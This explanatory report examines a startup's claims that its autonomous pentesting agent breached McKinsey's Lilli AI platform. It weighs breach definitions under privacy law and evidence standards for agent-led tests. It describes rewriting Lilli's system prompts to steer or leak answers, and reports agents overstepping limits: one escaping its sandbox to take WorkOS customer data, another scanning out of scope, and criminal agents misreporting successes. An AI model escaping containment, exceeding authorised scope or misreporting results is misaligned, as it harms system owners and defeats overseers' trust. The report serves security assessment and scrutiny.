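The alliance does not accept a good benchmark score as evidence of a good penetration test. It also says that a buyer learns nothing about a live system from a test on a copy unless the tester shows that the two match. But it says evaluators should give full credit to strong work by an autonomous system. When a tester overstates a real finding, the evaluator discounts the overstated part and can keep the rest. An assessor who applied that rule to the McKinsey post would come close to Kiledjian's conclusion, accepting the flaw and setting aside the unsupported counts.

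The alliance also asks for evidence that a single success cannot supply. A live break-in shows that an agent could get into one system on one day, while a controlled test can show how often an agent finds the way in and what it misses. Agents' results vary a great deal from run to run. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* includes an experiment in which each agent attempted the same scenario 100 times, with success rates from 25% to 85%. An agent that succeeds 25% of the time has about a 68% chance of at least one success in four attempts. Someone who hears only about the success can't distinguish that agent from a much better one that succeeded on its only attempt.

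Testing on live systems, however, gives up the controlled conditions that make tests comparable and reasonably safe, according to *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026). The paper proposes combining a fixed set of tasks, for comparing agents over time, with a changing set drawn from recently disclosed flaws.

The most awkward objection to the assessors is that all four people the alliance lists as the standard's lead authors and contributors work at Terra Security. Terra sells AI-driven tests of web applications, AI systems and network equipment and has raised $38 million in venture capital, according to SiliconANGLE. It could gain if the rules suited its own product or burdened smaller rivals. The reply is that the standard would bind Terra too, and that any test led by an agent would need an evaluator from outside the vendor who discloses financial ties. Kiledjian, who had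 no part in writing the standard, had also in effect made its central demand eight months earlier, when he asked CodeWall for evidence others could examine.

Nobody can use APAS to certify anything yet, because the alliance has not published the documents that evaluators need. This gives some support to the startups' complaint about waiting, although McKinsey fixed its flaw within hours without any standard.

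CodeWall is moving towards the assessors' view, at least in what it offers customers. On its home page, *AI-Powered Pentesting*, it promises reproducible exploits. According to CodeWall's announcement, its new technology chief spoke in November of producing "evidence defenders can trust". A paying customer can rerun a reproducible exploit on its own systems, but readers of the four public reports have nothing comparable.

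### Where the views part

All three groups accept that CodeWall found real flaws, but they use the word "breach" differently. CodeWall and much of the press use it when an outsider could have read data, while McKinsey's reply depends on whether anyone did read client data. The groups also disagree about whether an owner who fixes a flaw has confirmed the finding. CodeWall thinks so, Kiledjian thinks the owner has confirmed only the flaw, and the Cloud Security Alliance wants an independent evaluator to check each finding.

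CodeWall presents the agent's autonomy, including its choice of McKinsey as a target, as part of the achievement. Kiledjian finds that choice alarming, and the alliance does not treat autonomy as evidence of either good or bad quality. Price regards McKinsey's disclosure policy as explicit permission for the test. Kiledjian doubts that the policy covered exploring a production database, and under APAS a valuable finding does not excuse testing outside the authorised scope.

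They also disagree about the timing of publication. CodeWall published nine days after its agent found the flaw. By then McKinsey had finished its repairs and, Price says, agreed to the date. Kiledjian thinks nine days is too short to tell whether someone else had used the flaw first.

The last disagreement is over which results can be compared. CodeWall compares its successes with the firms' earlier tests, although its agent and those testers may have had different permissions or amounts of time, or tested different systems. The assessors would compare only results obtained under the same declared conditions. CodeWall came closest to this at McKinsey, where it also ran ZAP, a free scanner, against Lilli, and ZAP missed the flaw. That is a fair comparison with one scanner, but CodeWall has published nothing similar for a human team.

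## What counts as a breach

Whether an agent's break-in counts as a breach depends on the degree of the agent's contact with the data. Laws and industry definitions set different thresholds for when a flaw becomes a breach, so the same event can be a breach under some and not others.

### Reachable, accessed, copied, altered

Data is reachable when an intruder could read it with the permissions they have gained. They have accessed it once they actually read it, copied it once they take it away to keep, and altered it once they change or delete it. An intruder can overwrite a database row without ever reading it, and anyone who reads a record over a network has its contents on their own machine for at least a moment. The line between reading and copying is even less clear with AI agents, because the program that runs the agent has to send the language model everything it reads, often to another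 company's servers, and may keep a log of the exchange.

Almost all of the large numbers in the Lilli post describe reach. For example, CodeWall says the passages in the document store sat in a database "anyone could read". The access it reports is much smaller, mainly some employees' search histories, though it doesn't say how many. It doesn't report keeping copies, but it documented evidence for McKinsey, which probably included samples. It reports no deliberate changes. The flawed endpoint saved users' searches to the database, so the agent's test requests may have left a few stray entries there, a trivial change.

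McKinsey's forensic finding is about access to client data. It in effect covers copying too, since copying data requires access to it, but it does not cover reach or alteration. CodeWall's counts and McKinsey's finding can therefore both be true.

### What the size of BCG's warehouse implies

The BCG post gives enough detail to check whether a headline figure could be the amount of data the agent copied. CodeWall said the warehouse held 131.2 terabytes, which would take a little over 12 days to copy over a line running at a full 1 gigabit per second. According to CodeWall's timeline, the agent found the open endpoint on 12 March, CodeWall notified BCG the same day, and BCG fixed the flaw on 14 March. Even if the agent had copied data at that speed for all three days, it would have moved only about a quarter of the warehouse.

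The 3.17 trillion figure is more likely to have come from the database's own row counts, which can be retrieved without copying any rows, than from copied records. The dates alone don't rule out copying, since the transfer would take about 29 hours at an assumed 10 gigabits per second, which some rented servers can manage. But the agent received its results through a web endpoint built for analysts' queries, which is unlikely to have sustained anything close to that speed, and CodeWall says it kept access to a minimum. CodeWall also says that reading the records at one per second would take more than 100,000 years, which supports the row-count explanation.

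Price's figure of $20 for the model's usage at McKinsey allows a similar check. Model providers charge by the token, a fragment of a word. If the average message in Lilli ran to 100 tokens, the full set would come to 4.65 billion tokens, and reading it all for $20 would mean paying less than half a cent per million. Leading models cost far more than that, so the model can have read only a tiny share of the messages. An ordinary script could still have copied them without the model reading them, so this check doesn't show how much the agent's tools might have saved.

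The amount of data taken is also a poor measure of harm. An intruder could have requested only senior partners' pay from BCG's endpoint, and that short list might have done more damage than a terabyte of job histories.

### Access, acquisition and disclosure

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets a low threshold. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, explains the definition in its *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023). Under Article 4(12), a personal data breach is a breach of security that leads to the destruction, loss or alteration of personal data, or to "unauthorised disclosure of, or access to" it. Unauthorised reading is enough, even if nobody keeps a copy, but the definition does not include data that was merely reachable. The EDPB stresses that some security incidents are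 not personal data breaches. A regulator can still penalise a company that leaves data exposed, because the GDPR separately requires adequate security, and it can treat poor security and a failure to report a breach as two infringements.

Whether the GDPR applies also depends on the kind of data. It treats pseudonymous records as personal data. Pseudonyms make people harder to identify, but the EDPB warns that they don't make data unintelligible. Bain's billions of purchase records carried pseudonymous user IDs, so removing the names would not have exempted them from the GDPR if it applied to those shoppers, though the zip codes suggest that most of them were American. The GDPR doesn't cover truly anonymous records, so the dispute over whether BCG's warehouse was anonymised matters legally.

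US state notification laws differ on whether unauthorised access alone counts as a breach. Section 1798.82 of California's Civil Code requires an "unauthorized acquisition" of computerised data that compromises its security, confidentiality or integrity. New York's General Business Law, section 899-aa, counts either unauthorised access or unauthorised acquisition. Looking at a record without keeping any of it would clearly fall within New York's wording, but a company in California could argue that nobody had acquired the data. Both laws cover only listed kinds of personal information, such as a name together with a social security number, or login details for an online account.

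Under the US health privacy law HIPAA, acquiring, accessing, using or disclosing protected health information in a way the privacy rules don't permit is presumed to be a breach. The rule is in *§ 164.402 Definitions* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. The organisation that held the information can rebut the presumption by demonstrating a low probability that the information was compromised. It has to weigh at least four factors: what the information was and how easily it identifies people, who the unauthorised person was, whether that person actually acquired or viewed the information, and how far the organisation has since reduced the risk. The third factor distinguishes data that someone could have reached from data they did access, and the organisation has to produce the evidence on it.

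Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, an annual study that this year covers more than 22,000 breaches, uses the security industry's best-known definition. An incident compromises the integrity, confidentiality or availability of an information asset. It becomes a breach only with the "confirmed disclosure" of data to an unauthorised party, and Verizon specifically excludes potential exposure. This makes the definition narrower than those in the privacy laws, but it is also broader because it covers any data, including a company's internal documents, rather than only information about people.

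### The good-faith researcher

None of these definitions exempts well-meaning outsiders. The HIPAA rule excludes some good-faith access, but only if it was unintentional and the person belonged to the organisation's workforce or acted under its authority. California and New York exempt employees and agents who obtain the data for the business's own purposes. A penetration tester under contract might qualify as an agent. A stranger who relies on a disclosure policy might also qualify, depending on what the policy authorised.

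Good faith matters more when the organisation assesses the risk to the people in the records. The EDPB gives the example of data that mistakenly reaches a regular supplier, which the organisation knows and can trust to return it. That trust may remove the risk, and with it the duty to notify, but the EDPB says explicitly that a breach has still occurred. The example fits a startup less well, because the organisation may know nothing about how the startup handles data and the startup intends to publish an account of the episode.

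Switzerland, which has its own data protection law, offers a closer example. The *Factsheet for ethical hackers* from the Swiss data protection commissioner (FDPIC) describes a tip-off about a poorly secured database for private COVID-19 test centres. The commissioner investigated and closed the case without recommendations, after those responsible had acted promptly and proved that only the white-hat (well-intentioned) hacker had accessed the data. So the hacker's own access did not keep the case open, but the test centres had to prove that no one else had got in, which is stricter than reporting no evidence that anyone had.

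Verizon's figures suggest that in practice it often counts a researcher's discovery as disclosure. One of its categories covers staff mistakes, including putting a data store on the internet without access controls. Verizon says security researchers most often find these. It classed 1,750 of the category's 1,757 incidents as confirmed disclosures, so at most seven of the open data stores did not count as breaches. The BCG endpoint closely resembles these cases.

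Under all of the laws, the duty to notify falls on the organisations that hold the data. In the EU, the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, must record every breach. It must also tell the regulator, within 72 hours of becoming aware where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, it must tell the people themselves. A processor, which handles data on a controller's behalf, must alert the controller without first weighing the risk. Under HIPAA, the duty falls on covered entities, such as hospitals and health insurers, and on the companies that handle health data for them, as the US health department (HHS) explains in its *Breach Notification Rule*. A researcher who finds a flaw doesn't take over these duties, but one who keeps personal data as evidence may acquire their own, since someone else could steal that data.

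### Applying the definitions to Lilli

Whether the McKinsey incident counts as a breach depends on facts that neither side has published, so any verdict needs assumptions. The assumptions here are that the agent read a few employees' search histories, as CodeWall says, and kept small samples as evidence, but read no client data and changed nothing of substance. The other assumptions are that at least one of those employees worked in the EU and that the searches contained no health records, passwords or identity numbers.

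| Definition | Contact needed | Good-faith outsider exempt? | Who must notify | Lilli, on these assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Access to personal data, or its loss, destruction or alteration | No, but good faith can lower the risk | The controller; a processor alerts the controller | A breach, which McKinsey had to record and perhaps report |
| California | Acquisition of listed personal information | No; employees and agents only | The business that owns the data | Not a breach: wrong kind of data |
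| New York | Access to listed personal information, or its acquisition | No; employees and agents only | The business that owns the data | Not a breach: wrong kind of data |
| HIPAA | Impermissible access to health information, presumed a breach | No; workforce and people under the organisation's authority only | Covered entities and their business associates | Does not apply |
| Verizon | Confirmed disclosure of any data | No stated exemption | Nobody; the definition is for statistics | A breach if CodeWall's account counts as confirmation |

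The GDPR result rests on very little data. A search history tied to an identifiable employee is personal data, and an outsider read it without any permission that McKinsey has acknowledged. Whether McKinsey also had to tell a regulator depends on the risk. CodeWall reported the flaw the next day and few employees may have been affected, which lower the risk, but the endpoint had been open for an unknown time before CodeWall found it. McKinsey's public finding about other intruders covers only client data, so it doesn't show whether they read employees' data. The EDPB advises controllers to notify when in doubt. McKinsey's statement doesn't mention any notification.

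If the GDPR applied, the 72-hour period for notifying the regulator probably did not start with CodeWall's first email on 1 March, which contained only a summary. The EDPB considers a controller aware once it is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data, and it allows a short investigation after a tip from outside. McKinsey asked for detailed evidence on 2 March. By the time it had confirmed from that evidence that someone had read an employee's records, the 72 hours would have started. It could then have sent the regulator what it knew and added the rest later.

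If the agent obtained only row counts and never read a person's record, Lilli had a serious flaw but no breach under any of the five definitions, provided nobody else had exploited the flaw. If the agent read client conversations, McKinsey might have been a processor for some of its clients and owed them a prompt warning, and the HIPAA presumption could apply if the conversations included a health client's patient data. The headline figure of 46.5 million reachable messages doesn't affect either outcome, because the law depends on what someone read or took.

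CodeWall's number can still help a security team decide how urgently to fix a flaw, but "exposure" is a better word than "breach" for what it measures.

### Rewritten prompts as a harm to integrity

An intruder who rewrote Lilli's system prompts would have caused a loss of integrity, which these definitions cover poorly. The GDPR includes alteration, which the EDPB calls an "integrity breach", but only when the altered data is personal. A system prompt usually contains no personal data. HIPAA covers acquisition, access, use and disclosure, but not alteration. California's definition mentions integrity but requires someone to have acquired data. Verizon would class a rewritten prompt as an incident, because it reserves "breach" for disclosed data.

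It can look perverse that an intruder who read one European employee's searches would have caused a personal data breach under EU law, while one who spent a month steering the advice that Lilli gave to thousands of consultants might have caused no breach at all. Rajat Rai made a similar point to The Stack when he called the writable prompts "not just a data breach".

CodeWall says an intruder could also have altered the data in BCG's warehouse. Whether that would have been a breach under the GDPR, where it applied, depends on which data was altered. Falsifying a named partner's recorded pay would have counted because pay records are personal data, but falsifying a takeover target's cloud spending would not, although a client could lose far more money from it.

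Altered instructions can also lead to disclosure later. In one of CodeWall's scenarios, an altered prompt makes the assistant include confidential information in its answers, which staff might then paste into client documents or outside emails. The privacy laws might apply once someone outside received personal data this way, but that could happen weeks after the intruder had left. D'Angelo adds that a platform may keep the rules that route questions in the same editable form as its prompts.

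All of these harms were possible at McKinsey, but CodeWall reported only that it was able to write data. That doesn't show that any data was altered, just as being able to reach data doesn't show that anyone accessed it. Neither company has publicly addressed whether anyone else used this ability before 2 March. McKinsey's forensic finding doesn't settle this, because a person can rewrite a prompt without touching client data. For clients who received work prepared with Lilli, whether the prompts were intact matters as much as whether anyone read the chats.

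### How two databases labelled the case

Two public databases of AI harms list the McKinsey case as an incident. One is a monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. It automatically sorts news reports into incidents, in which harm occurred, and hazards, in which harm was only possible. Its entry, *AI Agent Breaches McKinsey's Internal AI Platform, Exposing Sensitive Data*, has an AI-generated summary and explanation, with a warning that the text doesn't represent the OECD's official views.

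The summary makes errors in both directions. It describes the agent as "gaining unauthorized access" to all 46.5 million messages, but CodeWall claimed only that the agent could reach them. It also gives McKinsey's finding as "no client data was compromised", which is firmer than "no evidence". The explanation justifies the incident label by "clear harm to property", but the page lists the harm types as reputational harm and harm to human or fundamental rights. The summary does correctly refer to 728,000 file names, where much of the press wrote of files.

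The AI Incident Database entry, edited by Daniel Atherton, is more careful. He says he classed the case as an incident rather than an "issue", the database's term for a lesser entry, because CodeWall alleged that its agent had entered a live system. If CodeWall's account is accurate, that is a sound reason, since an agent that reads employees' searches has done more than find a theoretical flaw. The entry lists McKinsey both as an alleged developer or deployer of the AI involved and as a victim, along with its employees and Lilli's users. A separate machine-made classification lists AI as the main cause and the outcome as intentional, although the SQL injection flaw came from ordinary programming.

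Neither label distinguishes the small amount of data CodeWall reported accessing from the much larger amount it could have reached. "Incident" is reasonable for the search histories if CodeWall's account is right, but the OECD's word "hazard" better fits the evidence on the messages and prompts. Counting entries in these databases to measure AI harm gives a test whose target fixed the flaws within days the same weight as a theft by criminals.

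## How a claim can be checked independently

Anyone checking a report like CodeWall's needs different evidence to establish whether the flaw existed and what the agent did once inside. Reproducing the flaw doesn't show which records the agent originally read, but an investigator may be able to list them from the server's logs without testing the flaw.

### From the vendor's word to an outside test

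The vendor's own validation is the weakest check on both points. Many testing agents, including ARTEMIS, have a step that rejects many bad findings before anyone sees them. But the vendor decides which findings pass, and it gains from a striking result. In its timeline for McKinsey, CodeWall records that it had confirmed the full attack chain and documented 27 findings on 28 February, the day its agent found the flaw. It doesn't say who or what confirmed the chain, and its post describes only some of the findings.

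A repair by the owner is slightly better evidence. According to CodeWall, McKinsey's security chief asked for detailed evidence on 2 March, and the same day the firm closed every unauthenticated endpoint, took a development environment offline and blocked the public documentation. Some of that may have been precaution, since closing an endpoint takes little effort and a careful company might do it before it had finished checking the report.

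A public statement from the platform's owner adds more evidence, and an admission that embarrasses the company is stronger evidence than a reassurance to its clients. Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026) describes an unusually full admission. WorkOS, which runs a platform for software developers, confirmed in November that a researcher's AI agent had broken into an internal sales application. The researcher had been running security benchmarks with ARTEX, an open-source testing framework, when the agent got out of its isolated environment. WorkOS called the contact unintended and acknowledged both its security failings and its delay in detecting the agent's requests. The researcher confirmed that the agent had obtained customer data and said that they had since deleted it. Both sides therefore agree that data left the system, though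 only the researcher has vouched for the deletion. CodeWall and McKinsey, by contrast, agree publicly on little more than that a flaw existed.

Acceptance by a bug bounty programme is stronger evidence that a flaw is real. Someone other than the finder, usually on the bounty platform's staff or the owner's security team, examines the report before accepting it, and a programme that pays for findings has a reason to refuse bad ones. The best-known agent tested this way belongs to XBOW, a startup that announced in June 2025 that the agent had reached the top of the US ranking on HackerOne, a large bounty platform that awards researchers points for accepted reports. By XBOW's own count, the agent had produced nearly 1,060 reports, which its staff reviewed before submission. Programmes had fixed about 130 of the flaws and accepted some 300 more. They had marked over 200 reports as duplicates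 of earlier ones and a similar number as informative, meaning that no action was needed. These figures are more useful than an account of one successful break-in because they include the failures.

The bounty route has come under strain since then. HackerOne moved companies into a separate ranking from individual researchers, and in January 2026 the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ended their bounty after a flood of poor AI-written reports. Good triage depends on reviewers having enough time. Acceptance also covers only the flaw and its severity, not everything the finder says about it, and the public often sees the finder's score without the report. CodeWall's McKinsey case may not have gone through this review. McKinsey publishes its disclosure policy on HackerOne, but CodeWall's timeline mentions an email to McKinsey's security team and no assessment by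 HackerOne's staff.

An outside forensic review is the best available evidence of what an agent read or took, because the investigators can work from the target's logs. But its independence has limits. McKinsey hired the firm that supported its investigation and published one sentence of the result. Infobae's *Un agente de IA hackeó en dos horas la base de datos* (2026) dates that statement to 11 March, ten days after CodeWall's first email. That may be enough time to trace one researcher's requests, but it is a short time to rule out every other intruder on a platform that had been running for more than two years.

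The strongest evidence that a flaw existed is an independent evaluator reproducing it. The evaluator follows written steps on the target, without the agent, and checks whether the same thing happens. Nobody has published such a test for any of CodeWall's four cases.

### Why agents can't confirm their own findings

An outside check is useful even when a vendor's agent has checked its own work, because the agent usually does so through the same channel that misled it. *ATOBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this by placing a program between each agent and a deliberately vulnerable practice web shop. The program passed the agent's requests to the shop unchanged and left the flaw open, but it rewrote certain replies. The experiment paired each run that had altered replies with one that had the same model, task and budget but unaltered replies. It covered five models and three tasks,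 with 15 pairs for each combination, for a total of 450 runs.

The three tasks involved an SQL injection, an access control flaw that let one customer see another's shopping basket, and a login token that contained a scrambled copy of the user's password. A run counted as a success only if the agent obtained direct evidence of the flaw and reported it, and its recorded actions supported the report. AI judges assessed every report without being told which model or condition it came from, and a human expert then audited all 450.

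The false replies lowered the success rate from 45.3% to 40.0% in the basket task and from 84.0% to 58.7% in the login token task. In both tasks an agent could get an honest answer by asking again or looking elsewhere. In the SQL injection task the rate fell from 44.0% to zero, for all five models. The program had made each successful injection it recognised look like a failed login or an empty search result. The agents took a median of 14 more actions than in the honest runs, nine of them repeats. The agent tried a different approach in 19 of the 75 altered runs and never recovered the proof, although a working route was still open. Doubling the time limit in a further 18 pairs did not help.

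These replies hid a real flaw, so the experiment mainly shows agents missing flaws and does not measure how often they would believe in one that a defender had faked. The models date from the first half of 2026, and the injection task's limit of 40 tool calls is tight. The result still matters for published break-ins, because an agent that depends on the target's replies has no other way to notice when one is false. Even when the replies were accurate, the agents got from evidence to a supported report in fewer than half of the injection runs.

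Check Point, a security company, found the opposite error among criminals, some of whose AI agents reported a success that had not happened. According to Shivam's *ARTEX explained*, the company published its investigation of ARTEX on 5 November, after gaining access to the databases of 10 misconfigured installations. These contained the operators' instructions and the agents' own records. IT-Online reports that in one campaign to steal cryptocurrency, the operator set 292 objectives and gave no further prompts. The agents produced 400,791 messages and 230 findings, including some serious flaws. Some agents also reported that they had cashed out stolen money, because a service's API had returned a "success" response, but the attacker's wallet held $0 and showed no transactions.

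Agents in another campaign in the same study checked their results better. They stole more than 300 certificates that developers use to sign iPhone apps, then tested them by checking the passwords, private keys and expiry dates and looking up whether Apple had revoked them. Only three passed. These checks used evidence other than the reply that had indicated success. In the cryptocurrency campaign, checking the wallet would have provided the same kind of evidence.

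A second model can't check a claim independently if it reads only what the first model wrote. In *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses*, dos Santos (2026), an independent researcher, proposes that no claim should enter a report without a record, such as a raw server response, that a check outside the model accepts. Agreement between models would not count as evidence. He proposes testing this rule by planting a convincing but fabricated record and seeing whether the finding gets through. In his own open-source tool, 27 fixed checks for particular kinds of flaw run before any models vote. When he tested some of his other safeguards on the finished program, it scanned a target outside the scope its operator had granted, and he reported that safeguard as only partly working.

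### How APAS turns a signal into a confirmed finding

The Cloud Security Alliance's APAS standard applies the same principle in much more detail. It grades a test's output on four levels, from "signal-grade" to "assessor-ready", and its strictest rules apply to the upper levels. The vendor first declares the test conditions, including how autonomous the agent was and who authorised it.

For the top two grades, the evaluator also needs an independent baseline, a list of what there was to test that does not come only from the agent's exploration. Without one, an agent that found and tested only 100 of a platform's 200 endpoints could appear to have covered everything. The Cloud Security Alliance recognises three strengths of baseline. The weakest is the owner's inventory, which may be incomplete. A stronger one is a list that the evaluator has directed or extended, and the strongest comes from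 a separate discovery tool that works differently from the agent. The top two grades require at least the evaluator's list. Anything on the list that the agent did not touch normally counts as untested.

Each suspected flaw then moves through a series of states, starting as an observation, such as an odd response or suspicious setting. It becomes a validated finding when the agent shows that it can exploit the flaw or produces evidence that the flaw exists. It becomes a confirmed finding only when the evaluator reproduces it, or validates preserved evidence of it, without relying on the agent's account. Several confirmed findings can count together as a confirmed attack path if they reach something that none reaches alone and someone reproduces the whole path. After a repair, the evaluator can record a retested finding. Claims that fail are unsupported findings, and the vendor must report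 false alarms separately from real flaws whose severity it exaggerated.

APAS sorts the evidence into four classes that roughly follow the same progression:

| Class | What it consists of | Can the agent supply it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| EV1, signal | Odd behaviour or a suspicious configuration | Yes |
| EV2, validation | A demonstration that the flaw is exploitable, or evidence that it exists | Yes |
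| EV3, traceable confirmation | An independent reproduction, observed on the target itself | No |
| EV4, impact substantiation | Evidence or reviewed reasoning for the damage claimed | Not for the higher grades |

Moving a claim from EV2 to EV3 requires a written reproduction procedure. It has to be precise enough for a competent outsider to repeat the finding without access to the agent, and it should include a control, meaning the response that a secure system would give under the same conditions. A control would probably have caught ARTEMIS's false login. Someone who entered a deliberately wrong password would presumably have received the same login page and success code, which would have shown that the agent had not proved it could log in.

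To confirm a flaw in access control, a checker must see the same request succeed for a user who should not be able to make it and fail for a control user. The success alone isn't enough, because the data might be open to everyone.

For the higher grades, the standard also requires proof of the flaw and its impact to come through a channel the agent does not solely control, such as a recording of network traffic or a monitor on the target. At lower grades, the vendor can use evidence its agent collected but must disclose this.

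Some flaws allow only one attempt, perhaps because exploiting them destroys something or the condition soon passes. The evaluator may then accept evidence preserved from the first attempt if six conditions hold. These include a hash taken on collection, storage that would reveal tampering, a documented chain of custody and, at every grade, a channel that the agent does not solely control. The vendor must label the result a "single-capture confirmation" and may not describe it as independently reproduced.

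An agent's own reviewing component can't supply EV3 by agreeing with the agent, even if it uses a different model or never sees the agent's reasoning. If the component sends the request again and reads the new response, the evaluator treats that observation like any other evidence the agent collected. If it only reads the report, it has done quality control. A vendor may not present agreement among its own agents as independent confirmation.

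A report with no confirmed findings must state which user roles, functions and boundaries the agent tested, what it didn't test and what limited the testing. If an agent fails to find a flaw a second time, the flaw may still be there, especially since agents' results vary between runs. Verifying a repair requires rerunning the recorded procedure. CodeWall's timeline marks McKinsey's repair as "verified" but doesn't describe the method, so a reader can't tell whether CodeWall repeated the original attack or only found the endpoints closed.

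### APTS and self-assessment

OWASP's APTS covers a different risk, that the testing platform itself does harm. Most of its 173 requirements, which are grouped into eight areas, concern keeping an agent within its scope, stopping it, supervising it and logging what it does. Tier 1 has 72 requirements, Tier 2 adds 85 and Tier 3 adds 16. There is no certification body, compulsory audit or fee. A vendor can assess its own platform and publish the result, although OWASP also accepts assessments by outsiders.

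OWASP's *Autonomous Penetration Testing Standard* (2026) puts its more demanding evidence rules in the higher tiers. A Tier 1 platform must hash its evidence, keep logs that reveal tampering, and disclose its false positive rate. The requirements to validate findings with evidence, put them through human review, and keep the audit trail separate from the agent start at Tier 2. OWASP's summary also lists "independently verifiable findings" under Tier 2, but in the full list of requirements, "Independent Finding Reproducibility" is only a recommendation in Tier 3. Three of the 16 Tier 3 requirements are compulsory.

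A vendor could therefore truthfully say that it meets Tier 1 even if no outsider has reproduced any of its findings. Meeting Tier 1 would still help a company decide whether to give an agent access to its live systems, but it would be very little evidence that a published account of a break-in was accurate.

### Limits of both standards

APAS has the better rules for judging a claim, but the Cloud Security Alliance has not yet published the evaluator guide, the registry of test profiles or the format for signed results that certificates depend on. Those documents are meant to set the scoring methods, the thresholds and the procedure for building a baseline. Until they appear, two evaluators could apply the same rules to the same evidence and give different grades. Vendors also can't publish a coverage percentage, because the alliance has not defined the unit to count.

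The alliance recommends evidence of impact for findings rated high or critical, but requires it only where a combination of flaws is claimed to do more damage than any single one. A vendor may also pay for its own independent evaluation if it discloses the arrangement. The standard covers only separate, bounded tests, so companies like CodeWall that sell continuous testing could make a claim about one defined engagement but not about the service as a whole.

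All of APAS's named authors work for Terra Security. APAS requires a steward that is independent of any single vendor in the market, and it forbids anyone to present a standard "authored or controlled by a market participant" as neutral. The alliance meets the first condition. It is doubtful that the document meets the second, though others may have contributed without being named. The alliance could settle the matter by publishing who took part in the decisions and how it dealt with comments, as another clause already requires.

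APTS has a similar but less visible problem. The project page for OWASP's *Autonomous Penetration Testing Standard* lists two leaders, Jinson Varghese Behanan and Shikhil Sharma, without their employers. Sharma co-founded Astra Security, which sells penetration tests, and Behanan has worked there as a security analyst. These ties don't make the requirements wrong, and people who build such tools know best how they fail. But buyers should know about the ties, and that sellers may then assess themselves against the standard. OWASP also classes the project as an incubator, its label for early-stage work, and the current version is 0.1.0.

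Neither standard helps much when the target's owner has not agreed to cooperate. An evaluator needs access to the system or evidence from it, and an owner who did not commission the test has no obligation to provide either.

### Grading the Lilli claims

CodeWall published its McKinsey post eight months before APAS existed, and only an evaluator could formally assign a state. The states are still useful for separating claims that the post combines. Based on the public evidence, and leaving aside authorisation, they apply as follows.

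| Claim | State on the public evidence | What could raise it |
|---|---|---|
| An SQL injection flaw on an open endpoint | Validated finding | An evaluator's rerun on a copy of the old version, or McKinsey's records of the attack |
| 46.5 million messages and the other counts | Unproven impact; unsupported if it means records taken | Row counts from McKinsey's database, and logs of how much the endpoint returned |
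| Reading employees' search histories | Observation | Paired requests from two users, or server logs of the responses |
| Write access to the prompts | Observation | A captured list of the database account's permissions |
| A changed prompt leaves no log trail | Not yet a finding | A look at the database's audit settings, or a test change on a copy |

CodeWall says its agent exploited the flaw, and McKinsey says it confirmed a vulnerability. For most purposes, that is enough to establish that a flaw existed. It is not a confirmed finding under APAS, because no evaluator has reproduced it and because McKinsey, in the statement The Stack quotes, refers only to "a vulnerability related to our internal AI tool". McKinsey did not say that the flaw was an SQL injection or that it was on an endpoint without a login. Kiledjian thinks CodeWall's technical description is sound, but he was judging whether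 it was plausible, not examining the system.

McKinsey fixed the flaw quickly, which makes the claim harder to confirm because an evaluator can no longer rerun the attack. McKinsey could rebuild the old version on a separate system, but the evaluator would have to check that the copy matched the original. Otherwise, the evaluator would have to rely on evidence from the first attack. CodeWall's own captures would probably not be enough unless something other than the agent also recorded the traffic. McKinsey's server logs might be enough, because the agent did not control them, provided they are detailed enough and McKinsey has kept them intact.

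The counts are claims about impact and would need EV4, but CodeWall published no supporting material for them. The figure of 46.5 million messages may well be right as the size of a table, which McKinsey could check with a single query, but it would be unsupported as a count of messages the agent obtained. Milliman wrote that the agent had pulled out the messages along with the "credentials" of 57,000 users. CodeWall reported 57,000 user accounts but did not say that it had obtained anyone's password.

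The figure of 22 open endpoints among more than 200 raises a smaller problem, because the agent took the total from documentation it had found itself. An evaluator would treat that total as the agent's own estimate of the platform's size, since Lilli may have had other endpoints, open or closed, that the documentation did not list.

There is some public evidence for CodeWall's claim of write access, but it is thin. According to CodeWall, the flawed endpoint existed to save users' searches, so the database account behind it must have been able to write something. That doesn't prove the account could overwrite the table that held the system prompts, because companies can restrict an account to particular tables. CodeWall does not say how it ruled that out. It could have shown that the account had this access without changing any data, by capturing the permissions that the database listed for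 the account. APAS accepts that sort of evidence for a validated finding.

Dos Santos's framework offers a neat way to record the difference. He arranges impact on a ladder that begins with reaching a system, then reading from it, then writing to it. He computes two scores from *g*, the ordinary severity score for the flaw:

- demonstrated severity = min(*g*, the cap for the highest rung that the tester proved)
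- potential severity = *g*

If CodeWall proved that it could read data but not that it could write, the demonstrated score would stop at the cap for reading, while the potential score would still reflect the danger to the prompts. This scoring doesn't penalise a careful tester for declining to overwrite a live system, and it shows readers which part of the risk is a projection. CodeWall's post presents read and write access as equally established, describing the agent as having "full read and write access to the entire production database".

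The claim that an altered prompt leaves no trace in traditional logs has the least support, although the press has repeated it. Infobae wrote that nobody would have noticed a change because it would leave no such trace, though the article also cited Kiledjian. The Decoder made much the same claim. CodeWall has not reported changing any prompt, so its agent had no opportunity to see whether a change left a trace. Even if it had changed one, an intruder working through a web endpoint would not normally see the records that a database keeps for its administrators.

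## How much the agent did on its own

CodeWall says that it sent its agent against McKinsey with "no human-in-the-loop". Others have repeated this as fact. *Developments in Accountable AI*, a page from the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, describes the agent as "operating without human intervention". But people can do some parts of a break-in while an agent does others. Someone or something has to choose the target, set the limits, steer the attack, check the findings and write the report. Whether that was a person or the agent differs from part to part in CodeWall's statements.

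### Choosing the targets

CodeWall's post gives two accounts of how McKinsey was chosen. It first says "we decided to point our autonomous offensive agent at it", and later that the agent "autonomously suggested" McKinsey, citing the firm's disclosure policy and recent updates to Lilli. Price's explanation to The Stack reconciles the two. He had prompted a model to identify high-profile organisations with public disclosure guidelines, along with a few other parameters that the article doesn't list. So a person wrote the criteria, the model proposed a company that met them, and CodeWall approved the attack. CodeWall uses the episode to predict that agents will routinely select and attack targets by themselves. The episode is weak support for that, because people approved the attack after the model proposed the target.

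CodeWall says the agent started with "just a domain name", but the model that proposed McKinsey already had information about Lilli. If the attacking agent received the same information, it knew which product to look for. CodeWall doesn't say whether the agent received it.

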